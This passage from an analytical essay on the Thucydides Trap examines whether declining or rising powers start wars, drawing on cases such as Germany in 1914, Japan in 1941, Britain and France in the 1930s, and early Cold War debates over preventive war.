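Three other "rising" attackers also had reasons to fear delay. Germany in 1914 feared Russia's growth, and Japan in 1941 was running short of oil under an American embargo. Gustavus Adolphus told his nobles in 1627 that the Catholic powers were coming closer like one wave after another, and the Hapsburgs were planning a Baltic fleet. If all four count as declining parties, the declining side struck first in at least six of the twelve wars instead of two. That count is generous, because almost every attacker fears something.

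### Recounting the sixteen

Steve Chan, writing for the Singapore research school RSIS (2019), warned that adding or removing a few cases could significantly change the evidence for the trap. The next table compares several versions of the case list.

| Way of counting | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allison's coding: any war | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Add Britain's acceptance of German unification as a peaceful case | 12 of 17 | 71% |
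| Drop the First World War | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Also drop the three cases that Waldron disputes | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Drop only Germany since the 1990s | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Count only wars in which the ruling power clearly attacked first | 2 of 16 | 13% |
| Also count the Crimean War and 1939 as first attacks by the ruling powers | 4 of 16 | 25% |

Counting only the wars in which the ruling power attacked first lowers the result a great deal, while dropping disputed cases barely changes it. Even the lower figures are very rough, since two cases in sixteen are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 38 percent.

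The second row comes from an objection by the political scientist Joseph Nye. In *The Kindleberger Trap* (2017), he argues that Allison's numbers are inaccurate because it isn't clear what counts as a case. Britain, the dominant power in the mid-nineteenth century, let Prussia create a powerful German empire, then fought Germany about fifty years later. This could count as one case that ended in war, or as a peaceful case followed by a violent one.

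Nye and Freedman object to treating the First World War as a contest between Britain and Germany. Freedman, a historian of strategy, writes that their naval race was over before July 1914 and that the war grew out of a dispute between Austria and Serbia, which Germany and Russia mishandled. Allison's team partly concedes this. In its summary, the team describes a second trap, between Germany and a rising Russia, and says the two rivalries together were mainly responsible for turning a Balkan conflict into a general war. But if there were two traps, the list should perhaps have two entries, making the total 13 wars in 17 cases.

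Freedman also asks why the list leaves out China's rivalry with the Soviet Union, which led to skirmishes in 1969 but no major war. He adds that China was relatively weak when it fought the United States in Korea, and later India and Vietnam. Chan makes the same point about Korea, according to RSIS. Wars between a strong state and a weaker one can happen without a power transition, which is another reason to want a comparison group.

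The peaceful cases are also evidence about declining parties, because leaders in them decided not to attack. The head of the British navy advised in 1904 that Britain could not escape an "overwhelming and humiliating defeat" in a war with the United States, so preparing for one was a waste of time. Lord Salisbury, prime minister until 1902, regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could still have reduced American power to a manageable level. Britain was worried about its decline, but by the time it faced the problem it had nearer enemies and no prospect of winning. Portugal's king in 1494 knew that he was hardly in a position to fight another war with Spain, and the pope, who had divided the new lands between the two countries, could excommunicate a monarch who fought on.

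### The missing Asian cases

Most of Allison's cases come from Europe. Ma and Kang, in *Beyond Power Transitions*, examine 1,500 years of East Asian history and object that the theory rests entirely on European examples. In their account, Asian dynasties nearly always fell because of rebellion or decay at home, not because a foreign rival overtook them.

David Kang gave several examples in an interview with ChinaTalk. China and Vietnam negotiated their border in 1084, and it is still in the same place. By Kang's count, the Imjin War, which began when Japan invaded Korea in 1592, was the only war among China, Japan and Korea between 1200 and 1800. That count must leave out the Mongol invasions of Japan, which began in 1274. The Japanese ruler Hideyoshi sent 300,000 troops, and Kang finds almost no record that he compared Japan's strength with China's. China sent an army that helped drive the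 Japanese out, then withdrew it without annexing Korea.

The interviewers made the good point that China was so much larger than its neighbors that none could challenge it, so the long peace may not show what happens when one can. Once Japan industrialized, it did attack China. Kang answers that even then Japan never matched China's strength, and that it was trying to survive among Western empires as much as to replace China. His answer is a reasonable challenge to Allison's coding of the war of 1894, but it also removes the best Asian example of a transition.

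The long peace under a dominant China also roughly fits Organski's view that a large gap in strength is safer than equality, so the Asian record is weak evidence against the claim that parity is dangerous. It is better evidence that Allison's list is incomplete, though the missing cases would not all be peaceful. For example, China's Qing dynasty struggled for over a century with the Zunghars, a Mongol confederation on its western frontier. Allison's team says it is now looking for regional contests to add.

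### Sparta's decision in 431 BC

The Peloponnesian War, which gave the trap its name, is not among the sixteen cases. Maurer (2017) recounts that Thucydides was an Athenian general who began writing history after Athens blamed him for a defeat and exiled him. He thought that Spartan fear of Athens had made the war inevitable, so on the simplest reading Sparta was a declining party that attacked while it still could. The Spartans voted for war, and in 431 BC their ally Thebes struck first by attacking Plataea, an Athenian ally. A Spartan army then invaded Athenian territory.

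But the Spartans were divided. King Archidamus urged patience, and E-International Relations' *Can the United States and China avoid A Thucydides Trap?* treats the debate as an example of a leader who could not hold back an angry public. Waldron adds that Sparta's ally Corinth had its own reasons for wanting war and taunted the young Spartans into supporting one. Archidamus then offered to settle if Athens would lift its embargo on Megara, a small state, and Athens refused. If the offer was sincere, it counts against a preventive motive, because ending the embargo would not have stopped Athens from growing. But the offer may have been a pretext, or a test of whether Athens would concede anything.

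The historian Donald Kagan questioned whether Athens was growing at all. As Nye summarizes him, Athenian growth had caused an earlier war with Sparta, but the balance had begun to stabilize before 431 BC. Athenian mistakes then persuaded the Spartans that war might be worth the risk. Waldron, also summarizing Kagan, puts more blame on Athens, saying it forced war on a reluctant Sparta.

Allison has an answer to Kagan, since his team treats fear as a separate factor from any real change in strength. That is reasonable, but it makes the case depend on what the Spartans believed, and Thucydides may not be a neutral witness. Freedman suspects that Thucydides wanted to protect the reputation of the Athenian leader Pericles, who had made some poor decisions before the war but could not be blamed for it if it was inevitable.

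In the National Defense University's *Thucydides' Other "Traps"*, Alan Misenheimer compares Allison's metaphor with what Thucydides wrote and finds no support for a general rule about rising and ruling powers. He gives more weight to leadership and domestic politics. Andrew Novo and Jay Parker similarly argue that Allison misdescribes the balance between Athens and Sparta and neglects their leaders' choices. Sparta may have been a declining party that attacked first, but the case is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

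### Xi and Trump in 2026

Politicians still use the phrase. Xi Jinping discussed the trap with Barack Obama, and he and members of his team have talked with Allison about how to escape it, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. In May 2026, Xi asked Donald Trump in Beijing whether their countries could overcome it (de Guzman, 2026, *'Thucydides' Trap'*, *Time*).

Xi raised the Thucydides Trap again at the White House on September 24. Garekar (2026), in *Trump, Xi urge pursuit of common ground as they meet*, reports that the talks aimed to ease tensions over trade, artificial intelligence and the Iran war, and that Trump opened them by recalling that the two countries had been allies in the Second World War. Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, thought Xi's statement that the trap "can be overcome" might be the most consequential sentence of the visit.

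Others heard Xi's words as an insult. *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face* (Hilden, 2026) quotes the strategic studies professor Phillips O'Brien and the former ambassador Michael McFaul, who both took Xi to mean that America is declining and China is rising. If American leaders came to share that view, Xi's call for cooperation would face the commitment problem.

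## Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Allison codes Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as rising powers that attacked first. Scholars who think decline leads to war often cite the same two attacks as their best evidence. Both descriptions are partly right, because each state was gaining on some rivals while falling behind another.

### Why the strongest army might attack

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the likely attacker is the state with the strongest military, once its leaders expect to lose that lead. Copeland assumes only that states want security and can't be sure what their rivals will want later, so the attacker doesn't have to be greedy or resentful.

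Copeland separates military power from economic power and from potential power, such as population and raw materials, which a state could later turn into wealth and weapons. A state that leads in all three but starts to fall behind in an arms race can recover by spending more. If it has the best army but a smaller economy and population than its rival, extra spending delays its decline by only a few years. Its leaders will then see the decline as deep and inevitable, which is when Copeland thinks war is most likely.

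Whether a declining state attacks also depends on the number of great powers. If there are only two, it can attack when it is equal to its rival, and sometimes when it is weaker, but if there are several, it needs a large military lead. Suppose a state has a strength of 100 and every other great power has 90. It has a reasonable chance of beating a single rival, but if there are three, it might have to fight a combined strength of 270. As Levy explains, a war can also leave even the winner too weak to face the powers that stayed out. And a declining state with several possible allies has a better chance of finding protection without fighting.

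Copeland and Organski disagree about whether Germany was the challenger or the leading power. Organski and Kugler measured power by national product, which made Germany the challenger and Britain the leader. Copeland looks at armies, and cites work by Kugler and William Domke that puts Germany in 1914 almost level with Britain, Russia and France combined. By that measure, Germany was the leading power and had the most to lose.

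Copeland concludes that the declining power brought on both world wars and seven earlier major wars, which are all nine of his cases. The ruling power clearly attacked first in only two of Allison's twelve wars. Much of this gap arises because Copeland's declining power is often Allison's rising one, and because a state can bring on a war without attacking first. Copeland's cases are also all wars, so they can't show how often a dominant power in decline stays at peace.

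### What German leaders expected from Russia

In the summer of 1914, Russia adopted an army program that would add close to half a million men to its peacetime forces by about 1917. It was also using French loans to build railways that would bring its troops to the German border much faster. France had lengthened military service the year before.

Russia's railways worried Germany's generals because their war plan was to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east, which would work only if Russia mobilized slowly. Levy notes that the generals were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to win against Russia and France together.

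Both beliefs could be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. If Germany had a strength of 100, France 45 and Russia 50, Germany would be slightly stronger than the two combined. If Russia then grew to 80, Germany would still have a clear lead over it, but this moderate growth in one rival would have reversed the balance that mattered to the generals, because France and Russia would now have a combined strength of 125.

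Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that sooner was better. The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that Moltke urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a war before Russia finished arming, and said that he refused. According to his assistant's record, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg said in early July 1914 that the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing. In 1918, Bethmann conceded that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

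These statements vary in reliability. The 1912 statement comes from an admiral's diary written at the time. Historians dispute whether Bethmann's assistant rewrote his diary entries for July 1914, and by 1918 Bethmann had a reason to present the war as forced on him. But the fear appears in several independent records, and it matched real Russian plans. It is harder to tell how much the fear contributed to the decision for war.

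German leaders had some idea of how destructive a war would be. The American Interest's *Danger: Falling Powers* (2018) quotes Moltke's warning that a war would destroy civilization in most of Europe for decades. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, finds that leaders in all the major capitals recognized that their decisions were hazardous.

Van Evera (1984) instead emphasizes Europeans' growing but mistaken belief that attackers would win short, decisive wars. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defense much easier, yet Bethmann expected a "brief storm." These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a leader can dread a war and still overestimate the advantage of attacking. But if Van Evera is right, German leaders exaggerated both their chances in 1914 and the danger of waiting, since even a stronger Russia would have found it hard to overrun a well-defended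 Germany.

### Austria, the alliances and Britain

The crisis started in the Balkans, where a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne on June 28. Austria's leaders saw Serbia as a threat to their multinational empire and decided to crush it. Germany promised its support on July 5 and 6. Austria declared war on July 28 and began shelling Belgrade the next day. Russia backed Serbia and ordered general mobilization on July 30. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and on France two days later, then invaded Belgium.

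German leaders may have wanted a war with Russia and used the Serbian crisis to get one. Or they may have wanted to rescue their only dependable ally and hoped that Russia would back down, accepting the risk of a larger war because they thought their chances would be worse later. In the second case, fear of decline made them reckless, but war was not their goal.

Bethmann's behavior toward Britain fits the second account better. On July 29 he sought a promise of British neutrality. That night he learned that Britain would probably join a war against Germany, and within hours he urged Austria to stop at Belgrade and negotiate. A chancellor determined to fight Russia before 1917 had little reason to do this, unless he thought British entry had made the war unwinnable. He soon eased the pressure on Austria, and Russia's mobilization then gave the generals the upper hand. According to Levy, German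 leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilize first. This would have put the blame on Russia if they wanted war, but it also gave Russia time to back down.

The other powers' behavior is a problem for any explanation based only on shifting power. If Germany stood to gain by fighting in 1914 rather than in 1917, Russia and France stood to gain by waiting. Yet Jack Snyder's *Better Now than Later* (2014) argues that all the great powers considered 1914 a favorable year for war, according to a summary by SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University. It attributes this to domestic politics and worries about allies. Russia, for example, could have expected its army to be stronger in 1917 but still have feared losing Serbia or French support in the meantime.

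According to H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholarly reviews, the historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar finding. He accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but finds that Russian and French leaders were thinking the same way. Levy asks why Russia took a confrontational position instead of delaying until its army was ready. He lists misperception, attention to different kinds of military power, and domestic politics as possible answers but doesn't choose among them.

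The German record supports Levy's view that the preventive motive does not cause wars by itself. Moltke had wanted an early war since at least 1912, but Germany stayed out of the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. The preventive motive helps explain why German leaders took such a large risk in July 1914, but not why Austria wanted to attack Serbia or why Russia chose not to wait.

A halt in Belgrade, with Austria holding the Serbian capital as security while the powers negotiated, might have settled the immediate crisis and prevented war that summer. But it would not have limited Russia's army, which was Germany's long-term fear. Probably no deal would have ended this motive for preventive war. Russia would have had to give up its new divisions and railways, leaving itself exposed to the strongest army in Europe, and it could have resumed building whenever it liked.

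### Japan's oil and ships

Japan's expected decline was easier to measure. Its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets and cutting off oil, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Admiral Osami Nagano, the head of the naval staff, told the emperor that the reserves would last two years, or about eighteen months if war broke out.

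Japan was also losing the naval race. The Two-Ocean Navy Act of 1940 had authorized an enormous expansion of the American fleet. Japan's planners expected the ratio between the two navies to worsen every year:

| Year | Japan's fleet as a share of the American fleet |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 70% |
| 1942 | 65% |
| 1943 | 50% |
| 1944 | 30% |

The Japanese navy had long believed that it needed a fleet at least 70 percent as large as the American fleet to defeat it after it crossed the Pacific. A common rule for gun battles held that a fleet's fighting strength grows with the square of its size. By that rule, a fall from 70 to 30 percent of the American fleet's size in three years would cut Japan's relative strength from 49 to 9 percent. The forecast was fairly reliable because Congress had already approved the new American ships and shipyards were building them.

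Attacking was also very risky. The American Interest quotes Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack, warning that anyone who had seen Detroit's factories and Texas's oil fields knew Japan could not win a naval race with America. Most Japanese leaders hoped to force a settlement with the United States, which they did not expect to conquer. They aimed to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and make the war too damaging for the Americans to continue. They also counted on Germany to defeat or exhaust Britain and the Soviet Union.

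Copeland's main theory doesn't explain Japan's 1941 attack on the United States well. Under the theory, a declining state needs a large military lead to attack when there are several great powers, as there were in 1941, but Japan was weaker than the United States. His book has chapters on Germany before both world wars but none on Japan. Levy, who thinks weak states rarely attack preventively, calls Japan an important exception.

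Levy also summarizes a later essay in which Copeland gives trade a larger role. Copeland argues that restrictive trade policies during the Depression threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed, and that its leaders, expecting economic and then military decline, chose war as the lesser evil. This explains why Japan was concerned about oil and acted urgently better than a comparison of armies does. In this account, Japan's weakness is also part of the motive, since a country that must import its fuel can decline very quickly if others stop selling.

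### Factions and the fear of losing

Japan could have avoided this decline by accepting the American terms, above all withdrawal from China. Army leaders refused because they had fought there since 1937 and did not want to tell the public that the deaths had been for nothing. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe could not overrule the army and resigned in October. The navy had serious doubts about a long war, but it had justified its budgets for decades by preparing to fight America, and its minister would not openly say that it could not win.

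In a domestic explanation, the embargo created the crisis, but Japan's divided government ruled out the peaceful solution. A government able to overrule its army might have withdrawn its troops when faced with the same fuel forecasts.

Psychology may also have mattered, because people often gamble to avoid a sure loss. Levy, citing work by Copeland and Jeffrey Taliaferro, considers Japan a good example of a decline that led to a very risky war. A simple calculation shows how much difference this willingness to gamble can make.

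Suppose Japanese leaders valued keeping their empire at 100, the American terms at 25 and defeat at zero, and thought they had a 20 percent chance of winning a war. War was worth 20 on average, so they should have accepted the terms. But suppose they saw anything less than the whole empire as a loss, and felt each additional loss less than the one before, with pain growing as the square root of the loss. Accepting the terms meant a certain loss of 75, with a pain of about 8.7. War meant an 80 percent chance of losing 100, with an average pain of 8, so they would attack.

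These numbers are invented, and the result changes easily. If the American terms were worth only 10, war would be the better choice even without any fear of loss. We therefore can't infer a psychological bias just because Japan took a terrible gamble. We would need evidence of how Japanese leaders valued the alternatives, but their records are full of statements about national survival that may have been sincere or may have been meant to win an argument.

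### The truce that failed in November

On November 20, Japan proposed a limited deal. Japan would stop advancing in Southeast Asia and move its troops out of southern Indochina, and the United States would supply oil and stop obstructing a settlement between Japan and China. American officials considered a three-month truce with some oil for civilian use. China objected strongly, Britain was unenthusiastic, and Secretary of State Cordell Hull dropped the idea. On November 26 he asked Japan to withdraw from both China and Indochina. By then the Japanese fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor had sailed, though Japan could still have recalled it.

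The truce would have faced a commitment problem on both sides. Japan could have filled its tanks and then attacked, so oil deliveries would have strengthened it as well as eased its fear. The United States could have cut off the oil again once its new ships were ready. Small monthly deliveries would have reduced the risk of Japan stockpiling oil for an attack, but they would have left Japan dependent on American goodwill while its fleet fell further behind. To make a longer deal safe for Japan, the United States would have had to slow its shipbuilding, but it also needed the ships because of Germany.

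The commitment problem explains why a truce was unlikely to last, but even a short one might have prevented the war. Japan's plan depended on a German victory, and the Soviet counterattack near Moscow began on December 5, two days before Pearl Harbor. Within a few weeks, Japan's leaders would have had good reason to doubt that Germany was winning.

The size of the demands is a simpler explanation for the failure. The United States wanted Japan out of China, and Japan's army would not leave. Even perfectly reliable promises would not have helped if neither government could accept any settlement the other would offer. Both problems were probably present, and the diplomatic record alone does not show which was decisive.

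### Gaining on one rival and losing to another

Whether Germany and Japan count as rising or declining depends on the comparison:

| Attacker | Gaining on | Falling behind | What its leaders feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Britain, in national product | Russia | Losing the ability to win a two-front war by about 1917 |
| Japan, 1941 | China and the European colonial powers in Asia | United States | Running out of fuel within two years and falling to 30 percent of American naval strength by 1944 |

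Germany and Japan both attacked states other than the rival they feared. Germany's first major offensive went through Belgium into France because its plan required it to defeat the opponent that could mobilize faster first. Japan attacked British and American territory at almost the same time, partly because its navy assumed that the United States would intervene if Japan seized the East Indies. An attack on one state can therefore be a response to the growth of another, so a study that compares only the attacker and its first victim may miss the attacker's decline.

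### Michael Beckley's stalled powers

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks that a state is most dangerous just after its rapid growth ends. In *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), he calls such states "peaking powers". Years of growth have given them strong armies and high expectations, and alarmed their rivals. When growth slows, their leaders can try reform, but it works slowly and hurts powerful groups at home. Expansion abroad promises new markets and resources and can rally the public.

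Beckley's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* counts a great power as a case if its economy grew by at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade or more and its average growth rate then fell by at least half over the next decade. He found nearly a dozen cases in the past 150 years and reports that none quietly accepted slower growth. Because the rule does not depend on whether a war followed, his list is better for estimating a base rate than a list of wars.

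The result depends heavily on what counts as aggression. The paper describes seven of the cases in some detail:

| Slowdown | What followed | Did the state attack another great power? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, late 19th century | High tariffs, a large navy, war with Spain and annexations | No |
| Russia, around 1900 | Occupation of parts of Korea and Manchuria | No; Japan attacked Russia |
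| Germany, between the world wars | Conquest in Europe | Yes |
| Japan, between the world wars | Conquest in Asia and the Pacific | Yes |
| France, 1970s | About a dozen military interventions in Africa over two decades | No |
| Japan, 1970s | Foreign investment, loans and longer naval patrols | No |
| Russia, after 2009 | Pressure on its neighbors and the annexation of Crimea | No |

All seven states expanded in some way, but only two attacked another great power. Even if the seven are representative, two in seven is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 71 percent. Expansion here also includes both Japanese companies buying real estate and Japanese troops invading China, which are very different. Great powers also expand when their economies are doing well, so testing Beckley's argument requires comparing these states with ones whose growth continued.

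Beckley distinguishes violent from peaceful expansion. He finds that all five states with government-dominated economies and closing foreign markets used military coercion or conquest: imperial Russia, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia. Japan in the 1970s could rely on open markets and did not need to use force. This explanation is plausible and fits the effect of the 1941 oil embargo. But three of the five cases are Russia under different governments, and five cases are too few to separate the effect of closed markets from that of dictatorship.

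A state's growth can also slow without the state declining relative to its rival. Suppose its growth falls from 8 percent a year to 4 percent while its larger rival grows at 2 percent. The state meets Beckley's rule, but over the next ten years it gains 21 percent on that rival. Its leaders may be disappointed, but they have no reason to think that their chances in a war are getting worse.

Germany in 1914 is an awkward case for the argument that states become aggressive when their economies slow. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley use it as a main example in their book *Danger Zone* (2022), but *Desperate Times* does not include it among the economic slowdowns it describes. German leaders feared Russia's growth, and a rival can catch up with a state even when that state's own economy is doing well. Japan fits the argument better, although its slump came years before 1941 and explains the invasion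 of Manchuria in 1931 more directly than the attack on Pearl Harbor.

In 1939, fear of decline probably affected when Germany attacked more than whether it did. The American Interest reports that Hitler thought Germany's lead in rearmament would fade as other countries mobilized, and that its overheated economy could not keep rearming at that pace without new conquests. But it also judges that he would have started a major war eventually. If so, counting the war as one caused by decline would exaggerate the effect of decline.

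Brands and Beckley extend the argument to ancient Greece in Foreign Policy's *China Is a Declining Power*, citing Donald Kagan's view that Athens became more belligerent before the Peloponnesian War because it feared losing its naval advantage. Athens would then be a declining party, as Sparta is on the usual reading. Both readings could be right about different kinds of power, since Athens relied on its fleet and Sparta on its army. But if either side can count as declining, the theory's proponents need to specify in advance which kind of power matters.

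Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022) criticizes *Danger Zone* for choosing one convenient explanation of 1914 and 1941 when there are many others, some of which have little to do with decline. This is a fair objection to using the two wars as proof, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong, and the evidence for Japanese fears in particular is strong.

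Beckley's warning about China also depends on what its leaders believe. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* reports that they reject the idea that their best days are over and see American influence declining instead. Leaders who expect to grow stronger have no reason to rush, even if an outside economist disagrees. Their public confidence is weak evidence of what they think in private, but Beckley's evidence of alarm is also ambiguous. Xi's internal warnings about a Soviet-style collapse, for example, may be meant to keep the party disciplined.

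Beckley himself now sees some hope in slower growth everywhere. He told Tufts Now (2026) that a world without rising powers might be less contentious. He also attributed the phoenix factor, the quick recovery of defeated powers, to fast-growing economies and populations. If growth stays slow, fewer states will have a rising rival to fear, but a state that attacks such a rival could expect its victory to last longer.

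## Britain and France in the 1930s and the United States after 1945: expected decline without attack

Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 expected to lose power relative to their rivals, and both attacked. Other states have expected a large loss of power and discussed attacking, but decided against it. Three of the best-known cases are Britain and France during German rearmament, the United States while the Soviet nuclear arsenal was still small, and the United States before China's first nuclear test.

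### The Rhineland in 1936

Britain was convinced by 1933 that Germany was rearming aggressively, according to a HistoryNet review of a book by the historian Joseph Maiolo. In October that year, after Germany left the League of Nations, the chancellor of the exchequer concluded that Britain should strengthen its defenses. Hitler confirmed the rearmament in March 1935 by announcing an air force and conscription, both banned by the Versailles Treaty.

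Britain and France overestimated Germany's strength because of bad intelligence. Such an overestimate can encourage a preventive attack, because the future looks worse, or discourage one, because fighting now looks harder too. In 1936 it probably discouraged Britain and France from attacking.

The Treaty of Versailles barred German forces from all German land west of the Rhine and from a 50-kilometer-wide strip to the east. History Today's *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland* calls this zone the one guarantee France still had from its victory in 1918, because it meant that the next war would begin on German soil. Hitler sent troops into the zone on March 7, 1936. French intelligence estimated his force there at about 295,000 men, many times its real size, because it counted police and paramilitary groups as soldiers.

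The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "urgent, brutal, decisive measures," but France would act only with British support, which Britain refused. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at the US Military Academy, thinks the French offer was genuine. He told the Carnegie Council (2019) that France was willing to push the Germans back across the Rhine if Britain gave it at least political backing.

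Lukowitz, in *Great Britain and the Rhineland Crisis of 1936*, is more critical of the French, whose government was unstable and showed little determination. The army wanted to mobilize before doing anything, and an election was only weeks away. An offer to fight that depends on an ally's consent carries no risk if the ally is sure to refuse, so Flandin's words are weak evidence that France would have marched.

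Britain's refusal to use force over the Rhineland was nearly unanimous. Anthony Eden, then foreign secretary, later wrote that "literally nobody" in the country was prepared to do so. Silverstone points out in New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) that this included Winston Churchill, who said after the Second World War that it had been the easiest of all wars to stop.

### Better later than now

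Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders made concessions to Germany to delay war until the end of the decade, when they expected British rearmament to have reversed the balance of power. In their account, these leaders believed that the balance had already shifted in Germany's favor by 1936. They understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. The more usual explanation for British policy is that its leaders misjudged Hitler.

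If this is right, Britain in 1936 thought it had already declined and was about to recover, so its best time to fight was later and it was not a declining party. In the two-round test from the bargaining models, a party whose chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.2 before subtracting the costs of war, far below the 1 needed for an attack. An earlier article by Ripsman and Levy, *The Preventive War That Never Happened* (2007), examines why Britain and France did not attack. Levy cites it for the claim that Britain's belief that the shift in power was temporary was the critical factor behind appeasement.

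France fits this explanation less well. Britain worried mainly about German bombers, but France feared the growth of the German army. France also had a smaller population and economy than Germany. It had a motive for preventive war but thought it could not risk fighting without Britain. A declining party that depends on a partner can act only if the partner also wants to fight now, and Britain preferred to wait because it expected its position to improve.

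Historians disagree about when Britain and France lost their opportunity for a preventive war against Germany. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* cites Stephen Schuker, who thinks Germany was already far stronger than the two countries combined by March 1936, so the last good chance came earlier in the decade. It also cites Williamson Murray, who thinks the Allies could have beaten Germany as late as 1938. Leaders at the time could hardly have known which year was best, since historians can't agree even with access to the archives.

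British military advisers still preferred to delay war during the Czechoslovak crisis of September 1938. The extra year gave Britain modern fighters and a chain of radar stations, but it also let Germany take Czechoslovakia's tanks and arms factories. Delay was therefore a reasonable plan for defending Britain against air attack, but a poor one for defending France on land.

### Doubts about what victory would bring

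Silverstone argues instead that British leaders doubted that even a successful attack in 1936 would make them safer. As Levy summarizes the argument, they feared that a preventive war would leave an unstable and illegitimate order in Europe and divide the public at home. Lukowitz notes that the moral case was also weak because the German troops had occupied German territory. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Silverstone calls the refusal to attack "a sensible strategic choice" in a situation that had no simple fix.

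His clearest evidence comes from Germany under Bismarck, who expected to win if he attacked. *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox* (Silverstone 2016) describes two occasions when Germany's generals pressed him to do so. In 1875 France was recovering quickly from its defeat four years earlier, and an army bill would add 144,000 soldiers and give it 19 army corps to Germany's 18. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff and uncle of the man who held that post in 1914, expected a French war of revenge by 1877 and estimated that waiting would lead to 100,000 more German deaths. In November 1887 he and his deputy asked for an attack on Russia that winter.

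Bismarck accepted that Germany's position was getting worse, and he did not question the generals' confidence. But he thought a victory would unite Europe against Germany. He had some evidence, because a rumor of war in 1875 had led the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, to explore an alliance with Russia to contain him. In 1887 Bismarck warned that if Austria attacked Russia on its own, Germany would not come to its aid.

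Bismarck's account of 1875 comes partly from his memoirs, and some historians suspect that he encouraged the war talk himself to frighten France. His refusal in 1887 is harder to dismiss because he was overruling his general staff.

Silverstone extends the argument to 2,500 years of history. He told the Carnegie Council that preventive attacks usually create the danger they were supposed to remove, because the victim wants revenge. He has found only two exceptions, Rome's destruction of Carthage and Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor. His warning is useful, but states attack the rivals they already fear most, and some of those rivals would have become more hostile even without an attack.

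### Washington before the Soviet arsenal matured

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Everyone expected the monopoly to end, so a large loss of power was nearly certain, though its timing was unclear. The mathematician John von Neumann and several senior air force officers were among those who favored attacking the Soviet Union before it was too late.

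Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, explains why preventive war appealed to airmen. They saw bombing as a way to win wars more than to deter them, and they reasoned that because no defense could stop every bomber, they should destroy the enemy's bombers first. One general said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." This argument applies to any war, including one that the other side is about to start, so not every officer who made it wanted a preventive war.

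American calls for preventive war peaked after the Korean War began in June 1950. NSC 68, a secret assessment of the Soviet threat written that April, had predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union could launch an atomic attack that put America's survival at risk. In a Gallup poll in July, 14 percent of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union immediately. In August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a Boston speech that Americans should become "aggressors for peace."

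President Truman publicly called preventive war "the weapon of dictators" and removed Major General Orvil Anderson as head of the Air War College after Anderson spoke in favor of one. In January 1952, though, Truman wrote in his private journal about sending Moscow a ten-day ultimatum backed by the threat of all-out war. He never sent it. The entry is about forcing an end to the fighting in Korea, so it is better evidence of anger at a stalled war than of fear of decline.

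Military weakness was an important reason for restraint in these years. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By June 1950 the American stockpile had grown to nearly 300 bombs, and the Soviets could attack the United States only by sending bombers on one-way missions or smuggling weapons into harbors on merchant ships. But the Soviet army could still overrun Western Europe. NSC 68 rejected preventive war partly for this reason, and partly because most Americans would find it repugnant.

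### How seriously leaders took the idea

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg finds that the argument for preventive war was common in the early atomic age, which he dates from 1945 to late 1954, and had serious supporters well inside the government. He disagrees with Bernard Brodie, who remembered its advocates as a small but earnest minority.

Trachtenberg also finds that the changing balance affected American policy even though it did not lead to an attack. American leaders avoided steps that might widen the Korean War in 1950 and 1951, when their forces were weak. Once rearmament had restored their advantage, they became more willing to escalate. If he is right, counting preventive wars misses some effects of expected decline, which can make a state bolder in a crisis without making it attack.

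Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, had the best military opportunity to strike first and seems to have thought hardest about doing so. By then the United States had over a thousand nuclear bombs. The Soviet Union tested a type of thermonuclear weapon in August 1953 but did not test a true superbomb until November 1955.

In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of maintaining the American lead indefinitely. He said that if the cost threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, leaders might have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment." Robert Powell described a similar route to war, which he traced to the yearly cost of deterrence.

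In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to deliberately start a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat became real. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to American principles. Eisenhower asked the National Security Council that year whether the United States should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and added that he had raised the question before and never as a joke. In public he said he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war.

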